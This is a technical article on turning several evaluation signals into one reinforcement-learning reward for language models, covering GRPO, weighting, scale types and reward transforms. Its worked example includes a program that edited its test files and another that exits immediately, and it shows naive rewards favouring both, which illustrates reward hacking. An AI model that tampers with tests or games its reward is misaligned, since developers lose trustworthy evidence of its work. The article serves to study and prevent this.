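# Combining Different Evaluation Signals in One Training Reward: Weighted Sums, Hard Gates and Thresholds

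## Why several evaluation signals must become one number

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the program to produce more attempts like the high-scoring ones. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use reinforcement learning late in training, when the model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. The algorithm uses a single number for each attempt, called the *reward*.

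On a maths problem with a known answer, the reward is easy to define as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Most of what people want from a model is harder to grade. Someone training a model to write software wants programs that work, would also like them to be fast and readable, and does not want the model to tamper with the tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of training with unreliable graders, describes "what you reward and how much" as a central difficulty of this kind of training, and mentions style, consistency and length as things a developer may want to reward besides correctness. Each goal needs its own measurement, or *signal*. These signals may be counts, times in milliseconds, marks out of five or rule violations, but the training algorithm takes a single number, so they have to be combined.

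### From a group of attempts to an update

A language model writes one token, or small piece of text, at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different texts on different runs, and training uses this variation.

A widely used recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same prompt several times. Each attempt is a *rollout*, and the rollouts for one prompt form a *group*: 64 of them per question in that paper, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's later report on its reasoning model. A grader gives every rollout a reward. GRPO then computes each rollout's *advantage*, which measures how much better it scored than its group:

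$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \mu)^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $\mu$ is their mean reward, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean.

Suppose four rollouts receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5, and the distances from it are −0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.5. The squared distances average 0.09, so the standard deviation σ is 0.3. Dividing each distance by σ gives advantages of −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. The update then makes the tokens of the fourth rollout more probable and those of the other three less probable, with the strongest push against the first. A rollout with an advantage of zero would not move the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*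 (Lambert, 2025) describes this as the model comparing several answers to one question and becoming more like the good ones.

The absolute level of a reward therefore means nothing by itself. A reward of 0.4 counted against a rollout in this group; next to three zeros it would have been the best result, and the model would have moved towards it. If all rollouts in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, which is why implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) add a small constant to σ.)

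Papers calculate σ differently, which can make their figures look inconsistent. The version above, with 1/G under the root, follows Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. For a group of two rollouts with rewards 0 and 1, it gives advantages of −1 and +1. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, report −0.7071 and +0.7071 for the same pair, which matches using G−1 in place of G. All figures from here on use 1/G. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by σ. When the reward combines several signals, dividing by σ also changes their relative influence, as discussed later.

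### Why the signals cannot stay apart

The learner cannot use the measurements separately because of the form of the update. *DeepSeekMath* writes a whole family of training methods in one form, in which the change to the model that would make each token more probable is multiplied by a "gradient coefficient". When GRPO grades whole answers, all tokens of a rollout share the same advantage. The rollout itself fixes the direction of the change, and a single signed number determines how far to go and whether to move towards the rollout or away from it.

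Suppose a developer keeps two signals separate, and a program earns an advantage of +1.2 for its tests and −0.8 for its speed. Applying both moves the model 1.2 steps towards the program and 0.8 steps away from it, which has the same effect as a single update of +0.4. Liu and colleagues propose computing a separate advantage for each signal, instead of adding up the rewards first and applying GRPO to the total, which they describe as the usual practice. But their method also adds the advantages together before the model changes. *DeepSeekMath* also describes grading each step of an answer separately, which lets different parts of a rollout receive different advantages, though each token still receives only one.

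That +0.4 reflects a judgement that passing these tests outweighs being this slow. Whoever added the two figures at equal weight made that judgement, perhaps without noticing.

The "reward hypothesis", which goes back to Richard Sutton, holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of one numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which this is true. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises the result, a reward can capture a set of preferences only if they obey the four axioms of classical expected-utility theory and a fifth about timing. The most relevant axiom here is completeness, which requires that, of any two outcomes, one ranks above the other or the two count as equally good. This rules out treating any two outcomes as incomparable. The paper borrows an example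 from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick cannot be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. Milliseconds and readability likewise cannot be ranked without specifying the respect in which they are compared.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against relying on a single number. It responds to a paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who hold that one number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and who regard methods with several objectives as answers to special cases. They seem right that a number can represent a weighted combination, but the developer still has to choose the weights. The wider dispute changes little for a developer using GRPO, because every rollout in the group receives a single advantage value. Leaving readability out of the reward is also a decision about readability, because it sets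 the weight to zero.

*DeepSeek-R1* contains an explicit example of such a decision. An earlier version of the model mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, so the team added another reward, the share of words in the target language. Their comparison showed that this slightly lowered the model's performance, but they kept it because people prefer text they can read. The team avoided adding helpfulness and safety scores together on any one prompt. Each general prompt belonged to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and only the matching score applied. The reward formula therefore needs no trade-off between the two scores, but training still involves one because the model learns from both sets. The proportion of prompts in each set presumably determines part of the balance that a weight would have set.

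### The kinds of signal

Some kinds of signal are harder to combine than others. The simplest is a pass/fail check, such as whether code compiles or whether a final answer matches the expected one. A fraction has more levels. In programming it is usually the share of tests passed, and in *DeepSeek-R1* one such signal is the share of words in the target language. A developer can get either kind of signal from the same ten tests by reporting the fraction that passed or only whether all ten did.

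Physical quantities such as running time, memory or length have units, often have no natural upper limit, and are noisy. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) describes training a model to write programs for graphics processors. The reward is based on how each program's running time compares with that of an ordinary sequential program. The method uses the median of five runs, limits the reward for extreme speed-ups, and penalizes programs whose running time varies a lot between runs.

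Ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5, are ordinal, meaning that a 4 is better than a 3 but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which studies models that predict how a software environment will respond to an agent, has a language model rate each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions and averages the ratings. Averaging assumes that all the steps are equal, which may be harmless.

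Learned scores come from a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human or machine judgements. *DeepSeek-R1* used one for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of answers with the preferred answer marked, and one for safety, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Scores learned from preferences have no unit and no zero. The standard method, described by Wang and colleagues, uses the difference between two answers' scores to predict how likely people are to prefer one to the other, so adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions. Learned scores are also easier to exploit. The DeepSeek team kept them out of its reasoning tasks because it feared *reward hacking*, in which the model raises its reward without getting better at what the reward is meant to measure. In the final stage of training, the team used preference-based rewards only for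 the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

Some signals mark violations that should disqualify an attempt. *MusaCoder* (2026) describes training a model to write kernels, small programs that run directly on a graphics processor. A kernel that hands the computation back to ready-made routines in PyTorch, a standard software library, may produce correct results at a good speed while evading the task. The grader treats this as a hard failure, and does the same with speed-ups too large to be credible. A violation is recorded like any other pass/fail check, but the developer doesn't want good results elsewhere to make up for it.

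### Sum, gate and limit

There are three basic ways to turn such signals into one reward. A *weighted sum* multiplies each signal by a fixed number and adds the results. A *gate* is a condition that must be met before the other signals count toward the reward. A *limit* requires a signal to stay above or below a stated level, such as an average running time below 100 ms, while training optimizes for the main goal. OpenEnv, a toolkit for building training environments, provides the first two as components named WeightedSum and Gate. The example in its *Rubrics* guide gives tests a weight of 0.7 and style a weight of 0.3.

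Two teams with nearly the same signals can choose quite different rewards. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), like *MusaCoder*, is about training models to write graphics kernels. Its reward is the sum of 0.4 for compiling, 1.0 for correct results and up to 1.5 for speed. The speed term is 0.375 times the square of the base-2 logarithm of the speed-up, so a correct kernel gains 0.375 for running twice as fast as the reference and the full 1.5 for running four times as fast. A kernel that compiles but computes the wrong numbers still gets 0.4, whereas *MusaCoder* gives positive rewards only to kernels that are fully correct and break no rule. *AMDKernelVault* gives partial credit because working kernels are rare in this kind of training, and the model would learn nothing from a group of kernels that all failed alike. The MusaCoder team put correctness and legitimacy strictly first and treated speed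 as secondary.

### Six programs for one task

For example, suppose a model has written six programs for one task with ten tests. The grading software has run the tests and timed each program, and a language model judge has rated each program's readability from 1 (poor) to 5 (good).

| Program | Tests passed | Running time | Readability | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 400 ms | 3 | |
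| B | 10 of 10 | 120 ms | 2 | |
| C | 9 of 10 | 90 ms | 5 | |
| D | 4 of 10 | 60 ms | 4 | |
| E | 0 of 10 | 5 ms | 5 | exits at once |
| F | 10 of 10 | 20 ms | 4 | edited the test files |

Before any formula comes into it, rank the six from best to worst, and note which pairs took some thought.

Ranking one program above another requires no trade-off if it is at least as good on every signal and better on at least one. None of the ten pairs among A, B, C, D and E meets this condition. Nobody will hesitate to rank C above E, but even that choice involves a trade-off. The two are equally readable, so it means judging that passing nine more tests matters more than running 85 milliseconds faster. Choosing between B and C is harder. C fails one test but is faster and far easier to read, and whether that makes it the better program depends on what the failed test was checking and who has to maintain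 the code. Only F beats other programs without a trade-off. It matches A, B and D on one measurement each and is better on the other two, but its 10 of 10 is worthless as evidence because the tests it passed are no longer the ones the developer wrote.

A ranking still does not determine the update, because the advantage depends on the distances between rewards as well as their order. Suppose the programs rank B, A, C, D, with E and F tied for last. Rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 1.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0. With the first set, C's reward of 0.8 is above the group mean of 0.5, so the model learns to write more programs like C. With the second set, C's reward of 0.3 is below the group mean of 0.4, so the model learns to write fewer programs like C.

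## Putting signals with different units on a common scale and weighting them

GRPO uses the distances between rewards, which depend on how the developer turns each measurement into a number. Suppose the developer defines the reward for the six programs as tests passed minus running time, without converting either measurement. With time in seconds, B earns 10 − 0.12 = 9.88, while E, an empty program that exits at once, earns 0 − 0.005 = −0.005. The ranking from best to worst is F, B, A, C, D, E. With time in milliseconds, B earns 10 − 120 = −110 and E earns 0 − 5 = −5, so E moves from last place to first and the ranking becomes E, F, D, C, B, A.

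GRPO's own normalisation doesn't fix this, because it rescales the total, in which the milliseconds already far outweigh the tests. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes the same problem in training a language model on two signals: a vote among the model's answers, which lies between 0 and 1, and a measure of the model's confidence, whose size depends on the vocabulary. When the reward combined them without rescaling, the confidence signal dominated the update by roughly a factor of ten and accuracy fell.

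### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Measurement theory sorts scales by how freely the numbers can change without changing what they record.

| Scale | Example | Permitted change | Operations that keep their meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | readability rating | anything that preserves the order | ranking, median |
| Interval | temperature in °C | multiply by a positive number, add a constant | also differences and averages |
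| Ratio | running time | multiply by a positive number | also ratios and percentages |

Averaging ordinal ratings can mislead without anyone noticing, because the result depends on the spacing between grades, which nobody has measured. Suppose two judges give one program 4 and 4, and another program 2 and 5. The first program has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. If the top grade is relabeled from 5 to 10, the grades stay in the same order, but the second program's average rises to 6 and it now ranks first.

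On an interval scale, differences between values are meaningful but the zero point is set by convention, so 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C. Reward model scores are also on an interval scale and have no natural zero. Running time has a true zero, so 20 ms is one-twentieth of 400 ms, and this ratio is the same in any unit.

Some training methods use operations that may not be valid for their signals. *SAW* (2026), a method for adjusting weights during training, compares signals by their coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Changing a signal's unit does not affect this coefficient, but moving its zero point does. For example, the six readability ratings have a coefficient of 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 0.38 when the same grades are renumbered from 0 to 4.

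### Why a geometric mean suits ratio scales

Economists met this problem when they tried to summarize the state of a country's environment in one number. Ebert and Welsch studied it using social choice theory in *Meaningful environmental indices* (2004), and Welsch presents the results in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*. An index counts as meaningful if its ranking stays the same under every permitted change of scale.

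His example uses Dutch data for 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kg per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The plain average of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255, which looks like an improvement. With phosphorus measured in units one-tenth the size, the average rose from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean, here the square root of the product, fell by about 1.8% in both cases, from 253.5 to 249.0 with the original units and from 801.6 to 787.4 with the smaller ones.

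The general form is

$$G = x_1^{w_1} \times x_2^{w_2} \times \dots \times x_n^{w_n},$$

where the $x_k$ are the measurements and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Switching $x_1$ from seconds to milliseconds multiplies every program's $G$ by the same factor, $1000^{w_1}$, and so leaves the ranking alone. For positive ratio-scale quantities whose units can change independently, the weighted geometric mean is meaningful. The arithmetic mean is meaningful only if all the units change together. With interval scales whose units and zeros can change independently, Welsch reports that the only rankings to survive follow one variable and ignore the others. Mixing such a variable with a ratio-scale one leads to the same dead end.

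That result assumes the weights stay fixed when the units change. Under this assumption, it rules out any formula for the six programs, because a readability rating uses a scale even weaker than an interval scale. But a developer who moves from seconds to milliseconds can divide the weight on time by 1,000, and the sum then ranks the programs as before. Sums remain usable as long as the developer states each weight together with its unit.

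A ranking that doesn't depend on units can still be a poor one. If we leave out readability and score by the geometric mean of tests passed and speed, where speed is one divided by running time, the order is F, C, B, D, A, E in any unit of time. D ranks above A, even though D fails six of its ten tests and A passes all of them, because D is more than six times as fast.

The geometric mean also limits how far one signal can make up for another. In a sum, the same gain in speed offsets one more failed test no matter how few tests still pass. In an equally weighted geometric mean, halving one quantity is offset only by doubling another, so one more failed test requires a larger proportional gain in speed when fewer tests pass. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, list this among the reasons for moving from arithmetic to geometric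 averages and give the Human Development Index as an example.

### Equal weights for the six programs

The usual practice in reward design is to put every signal on a scale from 0 to 1 and then take a weighted average. For the six programs, the share of tests passed already lies in that range. The other two signals can use

$$\text{speed} = 1 - \frac{t}{400}, \qquad \text{readability} = \frac{r-1}{4},$$

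with $t$ the running time in milliseconds and $r$ the rating. A time of 400 ms scores 0 and a time of zero would score 1. Equal weights then give the following rewards.

| Program | Tests | Speed | Readability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
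| F | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The program that edited its tests gets the highest reward, and the program that does nothing scores higher than A and B, which are both correct. In GRPO these rewards become advantages of −1.49 for A, −0.44 for B, +1.27 for C, −0.32 for D, −0.35 for E and +1.33 for F. The model would learn to tamper with tests, and it would be pushed hardest away from A, which is correct but slow.

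A geometric mean of the same three scores would fix the problem with E, whose zero for tests makes the whole product zero, but it would also give A a reward of zero because A's speed score is zero. E scores zero because it passed no tests, whereas A scores zero only because the speed scale ends at 400 ms. If the scale ended at 1,000 ms, A's speed score would be 0.6 and its geometric mean 0.67, ahead of B at 0.60 and D at 0.66. The geometric mean suits running time because running time has a natural zero, and subtracting the time from a chosen limit replaces that zero with an arbitrary one. The readability formula also creates an arbitrary zero, so any program rated 1 would get a reward of zero just because the grades start at 1.

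*OneTrans-GSR* (2026) uses a geometric mean to combine predicted clicks, orders, sales value and repeat purchases into one reward for arranging products and videos on a shopping platform. For each request, the system samples a group of arrangements and rescales each prediction so that the worst arrangement gets 0 and the best gets 1. It then raises every score below 0.0001 to that value, because a single zero would make the whole mean zero. The choice of minimum determines how much a very low score reduces the reward. With four equal weights, a score of 0.0001 multiplies the reward by 0.1, and a minimum of 0.00000001 would multiply it by 0.01. Among the six programs, a minimum of 0.0001 would give A a reward of 0.037 and E, the empty program, a reward of 0.046, so E would again rank above A.

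No way of combining the signals was clearly best in the paper's comparison. Relative to the platform's earlier system, the geometric mean raised predicted scores by 31% for orders and 29% for sales value, compared with 26% and 21% for ordinary GRPO. GDPO, Liu and colleagues' method of normalising each signal before adding them, did best on clicks, with a gain of 15% against 8% for the geometric mean. These gains are reward-model estimates, and *OneTrans-GSR* cautions that their day-to-day variation does not support a statistically significant ranking of the methods.

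### What each conversion assumes

Scaling by a fixed range, such as 0 to 400 ms, gives every millisecond equal value and requires a decision about values outside the range. Clamping them to the nearest end is common, but the ends have to match the scale of the raw numbers. An example in OpenEnv's *Rubrics* guide asks a judge for a rating from 0 to 10, and a code comment describes clamping the score to the range 0 to 1. Taken literally, this would turn every rating from 1 to 10 into a 1. Dividing the ratings by ten first would preserve the differences between them.

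Two signals with the same range are not necessarily equally important. *DECOMPOSER* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to turn recorded notes into short music programs. It scored faithfulness by how well the notes matched, and readability as the share of twelve yes/no checks that a judge model marked as met. Both scores run from 0 to 1. If they were added directly at equal weight, meeting one more check would raise the reward as much as a gain of about 0.083 in the note-matching score, whether or not that was an appropriate trade-off. *DECOMPOSER* instead normalises each signal within the group before adding them. Counting checks avoids the spacing problem of a 1-to-5 rating, but it treats all twelve checks as equally important.

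The range can also come from the group itself, as in *OneTrans-GSR*. The value of a millisecond then depends on which other programs are in the group. The six running times span 395 ms. Removing A cuts the span to 115 ms, so the 30 ms difference between B and C counts for more than three times as much. Welsch raises this objection against all scales that take their ends, mean or spread from the data, since new observations can change these values.

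A z-score applies GRPO's advantage formula to a single signal, so it expresses each value as a number of standard deviations from the average. Adding z-scores at equal weight assumes that a typical difference in one signal matters as much as a typical difference in another. One extreme value can squeeze the others into a narrow range. For the speed of the six programs, A gets −2.14, and the other five all lie between −0.03 and +0.83. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) computes z-scores for its two auxiliary signals within each batch and adds them to the main reward at a weight of 0.1 each. Taking the mean and standard deviation from a fixed reference set instead keeps the conversion the same for every group. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that correlation between normalised signals changes their influence, so even with a fixed reference set the stated weights may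 not be the ones that apply.

Ranks keep only the order of the values, which is all the information ordinal ratings contain. For running time they discard a lot, since the step from 20 to 5 ms counts as much as the step from 400 to 120 ms. A program's rank also depends on which other programs are in the group. If each program gets one point per signal for every program it beats and half a point for every tie, the empty program E gets 9.5 points and C, which passes nine tests, gets only 8.5. Without F, C and E tie at 7.5, because E's lead came only from F running slower than E and faster than C. Comparing two at a time can even give circular results. In Welsch's example with three pollutants, pollution rises from the first year to the second and again from the second to the third, yet a direct comparison finds less pollution in the third year than in the first.

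A logarithm makes equal ratios count equally, so going from 400 to 200 ms earns as much as going from 10 to 5 ms. It requires positive numbers with a true zero. For the six programs,

$$\text{speed} = \frac{\log(400/t)}{\log 80}$$

gives 0 at 400 ms and 1 at 5 ms. On this scale E's lead over D in speed grows from 0.14 to 0.57, and E overtakes D, with 0.67 against 0.53. It is also well ahead of B, at 0.51. A logarithm suits cases where each doubling of speed is a comparable achievement, as is often true in optimising code. It is a poor fit if users cannot tell 20 ms from 5 ms.

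A saturating curve flattens out once a value is good enough. A simple version gives speed a score of 1 if the time t is 100 ms or less, and 100/t if it is longer. The table shows the equally weighted reward with each of the three speed scales.

| Program | Straight line | Logarithm | Full marks below 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
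| D | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| E | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| F | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

With the saturating curve, C comes first and E falls behind B, because exiting after 5 ms no longer earns extra reward. E still beats A.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) uses such a curve from economics, where an extra loaf of bread means more to a hungry person than to someone with plenty of food. The transformation has three settings: a threshold, the slope of the straight line below it, and the curvature above it. A search over a small set of values led to a threshold of 0, with a score $r$ becoming $\ln(1+r)$ above zero and $2r$ below.

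The test used Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and transformed only the harmlessness score. A larger model then compared the trained model's answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, it preferred the answers from the model trained with the transformed score in 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Most of the benefit seems to come from the steeper line. Without it, helpfulness dropped severely because the model began to dodge questions, whereas straightening the curve above the threshold made little difference. A threshold of 0 has no meaning for other reward models, though, because the zero of a learned score is arbitrary.

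### Turning scores into probabilities of being acceptable

Another way to put signals on a common scale is to convert each one into an estimate of the probability that the answer is good enough in that respect. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) presents a method based on this idea. The experiments used models that are now several generations old, but the reasoning still applies.

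It starts from the Bradley-Terry model, the usual basis for reward models. As Lambert explains, this model gives every answer a hidden strength and treats people's choices as a noisy reflection of it. The probability that someone prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, not the standard deviation. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and a lead of 2.2 raises it to 90%.

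Only differences between scores are meaningful, so Wang and colleagues chose a reference answer for each prompt and called an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the model before training and used the estimated 85th percentile of such answers' scores as the reference score. The probability that an answer is good is $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $r^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference score.

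The reward is the logarithm of that probability, for a reason that has to do with the training objective. Training of this type maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. In theory, the best possible model multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{u/\gamma}$, where $u$ is its reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues wanted a model that behaves like the original one with the bad answers filtered out, which for $\gamma = 1$ means multiplying each answer's probability by the chance that it is good. The two agree if $u$ is the logarithm of that chance. With several properties, the chance that an answer is good in every respect is the product of the separate chances, provided that the judgements are independent. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

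$$u = \sum_{k} \log \sigma\left(r_k - r_k^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

A sum of these terms therefore acts like a logical AND. For example, one answer might have a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, while another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. The plain sum of the reward-model scores, measured from the references, is 4.39 for both answers, but the chance of being good on both properties is 81% for the balanced answer and about 45% for the lopsided one. With $\gamma = 1$, training on the transformed sum raises the balanced answer's probability 1.8 times as much as the lopsided one's.

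The transformation also gives less reward for improving answers that are already good. Raising a score from 3 below the reference to the reference adds 2.36 to the transformed score, while raising it from the reference to 3 above adds 0.64. If one answer has a 99.9% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99% chance, training on the untransformed scores makes the better answer about ten times as probable relative to the other as it was before training. Training on the transformed scores makes it only 1.01 times as probable. Reward models are unlikely to be reliable enough to justify the larger shift.

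This sum has no weights, so the references determine how much each term influences training. A low reference for helpfulness is easy to exceed, so the helpfulness term soon flattens out and training concentrates on harmlessness.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and reward models of 220 million parameters. They compared it with a weighted sum of the raw scores, trying weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reporting the best. An answer counted as a win only if it beat the original model's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often, and by a large margin when training moved the model far from its starting point, where the raw sum suffered from reward hacking. It also won more often when they picked the best of several samples without training, so the gain does not come only from better behaviour during optimisation. In their tests on helpfulness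 alone, using the logarithm and sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero gave worse results than the baseline.

This method's weak point is its assumption that the judges are independent. If two judges look for nearly the same thing and each gives an answer an 80% chance of passing, multiplying their probabilities counts the shared concern twice and gives 64%, although the true chance of satisfying both is close to 80%. GRPO also divides by each group's standard deviation, which in effect changes the strength of the penalty from prompt to prompt, so the method no longer matches filtering exactly.

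Later work has mostly used the method as a baseline. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes using the probability without the logarithm and averaging over several reference answers. Adding such probabilities across properties would give the expected number of properties on which the answer is good, which is a different goal from being good on all of them. *CSPF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined three reward models and measured how often the combined score picked the answer that people preferred. The log-sigmoid sum did so in 56.58% of cases and a plain average of z-scores in 56.49%. On data from a different source, the figures were 59.54% and 58.93%. The best of the three reward models did better alone, with 60.43% and 60.24%. People were choosing the better answer overall, not requiring it to pass on each property, so there was little reason for an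 AND to help here.

For the six programs, a developer would have to state how likely a program with nine passed tests is to be acceptable, and how likely a program with none is. If the developer puts the chance for a program with none at one in a thousand, E can no longer get the top score, however fast it is. F keeps its high score because its recorded test result looks perfect.

### Weights as exchange rates

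Most developers use a weighted sum, and its weights are easy to misread. In the equally weighted reward, passing one more of the ten tests counts as much as saving 40 ms or gaining 0.4 of a readability point, because each adds 0.1 to its own score. These trade-offs are the same anywhere on the scale, and few people would accept them if asked directly.

They explain the odd results in the first table. B passes ten more tests than E, but E is 115 ms faster, which is worth 2.9 tests, and three points more readable, which is worth 7.5. These advantages total 10.4 tests, so E, the empty program, scores higher than B. D scores slightly higher than E because it passes four more tests, while E's advantages of 55 ms and one readability point are worth 3.9 tests together.

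The rates at which signals trade off depend on both their weights and their scales. If signal $k$ has weight $w_k$ and its scale has length $L_k$ in raw units (10 tests, 400 ms, 4 rating points), a change of one raw unit changes the reward by $w_k/L_k$. If the speed scale is lengthened from 400 to 1,000 ms and the weights stay the same, passing one more test is worth as much as saving 100 ms, up from 40 ms. On the logarithmic scale, passing one more test is worth as much as making the program run 1.55 times as fast. That saves 142 ms for a program that takes 400 ms, but only 7 ms for one that takes 20 ms.

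Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, criticise the common advice to give larger weights to more important components. They argue that a weight in a sum can only be a rate of substitution. In their example, an index balances the loss of one percentage point of protected species against 100 million euros of national income. If the index uses income per head instead, the same trade-off might be 100 euros, so the ratio of the weights has to change by a factor of a million even though the preferences are the same. Dividing each figure by the leading country's figure doesn't help, because the weights then depend on which country leads.

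*ABot-OCR Technical Report* (2026), on a model that reads documents, still follows the practice they object to. It combines z-scores for text, formulas, tables and structure with weights of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, to prioritise accurate reading over structure. These weights make one standard deviation of structure count as much as half a standard deviation of text. Whether that favours reading depends on how much the model's attempts vary in each respect, which can't be determined from the weights alone. The same issue arises with any weighted sum, because a signal's effective weight during training is its weight times its spread within the group, as discussed later.

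### Setting weights from stated exchange rates

Munda and Nardo instead recommend deriving the weights from trade-offs. The developer states pairs of changes that would leave them indifferent, then calculates the weights from those statements. For $n$ signals, this takes $n-1$ such statements plus the convention that the weights add up to 1, which OpenEnv's WeightedSum also requires. The convention doesn't affect the ranking, because multiplying all weights by the same number changes only the size of the reward.

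Suppose the developer of the six programs would trade one test in ten for 200 ms, or for two readability points. On the original scales,

$$0.1\,w_{\text{tests}} = \frac{200}{400}\,w_{\text{speed}}, \qquad 0.1\,w_{\text{tests}} = \frac{2}{4}\,w_{\text{read}}.$$

Speed and readability each get one-fifth of the weight on tests, so the weights are 0.714 for tests and 0.143 for each of the other two. The rewards are now 0.79 for A, 0.85 for B, 0.90 for C, 0.51 for D, 0.28 for E and 0.96 for F. E is last, and all the programs that pass at least nine tests are ahead of D. C still beats B because its three extra readability points are worth 1.5 tests and its 30 ms speed advantage is worth another 0.15, which together outweigh the one test it fails. If a developer thinks B should rank higher, two readability points are too few to offset one test.

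If the speed scale ran to 1,000 ms, the same stated rates would give weights of 0.588, 0.294 and 0.118. The weight on speed has doubled, but the ranking of the programs and the relative distances between them stay the same. Because the stated rates don't change with the scale, it makes sense to record them alongside the weights.

It helps to ask for the same rate at more than one point. Someone who would give up one passed test to cut running time from 400 to 200 ms may refuse to give one up to cut it from 220 to 20 ms. A linear scale cannot represent both answers, so the developer needs a logarithm or a saturating curve before choosing weights. Munda and Nardo warn that the method is laborious and assumes exact measurements, but running times and judges' ratings are noisy. The same arithmetic can also recover the rates implied by an existing reward, and researchers have used it to examine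 published rewards for self-driving cars, as discussed later.

No choice of positive weights can rank F below A, B or D, because F is no worse than any of them on every signal and better on at least one.

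## How normalisation during training changes the weights

A developer fixes the weights before training, but a signal's influence on the update also depends on how much its scores vary within each group of rollouts. GRPO only compares rollouts within a group, so a signal that gives them all the same score has no influence, whatever its weight.

### Effective weight

Let $s_{ik}$ be the score of rollout $i$ on signal $k$, and $w_k$ the weight of that signal. Within the group, the signal has mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, and subtracting its mean amounts to subtracting each signal's mean separately. The advantage is therefore

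$$A_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_k w_k\,(s_{ik}-\mu_k) = \sum_k \frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sigma}\; z_{ik}, \qquad z_{ik} = \frac{s_{ik}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

The z-scores $z_{ik}$ have a standard deviation of 1 for every signal that varies, so the signals' relative influence depends on the factor in front of each z-score. That factor is proportional to $w_k\sigma_k$, the signal's weight times its standard deviation. This product is the signal's *effective weight*.

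Suppose the reward for the six programs is the share of tests passed minus 0.01 times the running time in milliseconds. Multiplying each weight by the spread of its signal gives an effective weight of 0.385 for tests (1 × 0.385) and 1.33 for running time (0.01 × 133 ms). Running time therefore counts about 3.5 times as much as tests, although its stated weight is a hundred times smaller. E, the program that exits at once, gets a higher advantage (+0.33) than B, which passes every test (+0.20).

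Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive how strongly the advantage correlates with each signal. If the signals don't correlate with one another, the answer is $w_k\sigma_k/\sigma$. Otherwise each of the other signals adds its own effective weight times its correlation with signal $k$:

$$\text{corr}(s_k, A) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(w_k\sigma_k + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j\sigma_j\,\rho_{jk}\Big)$$

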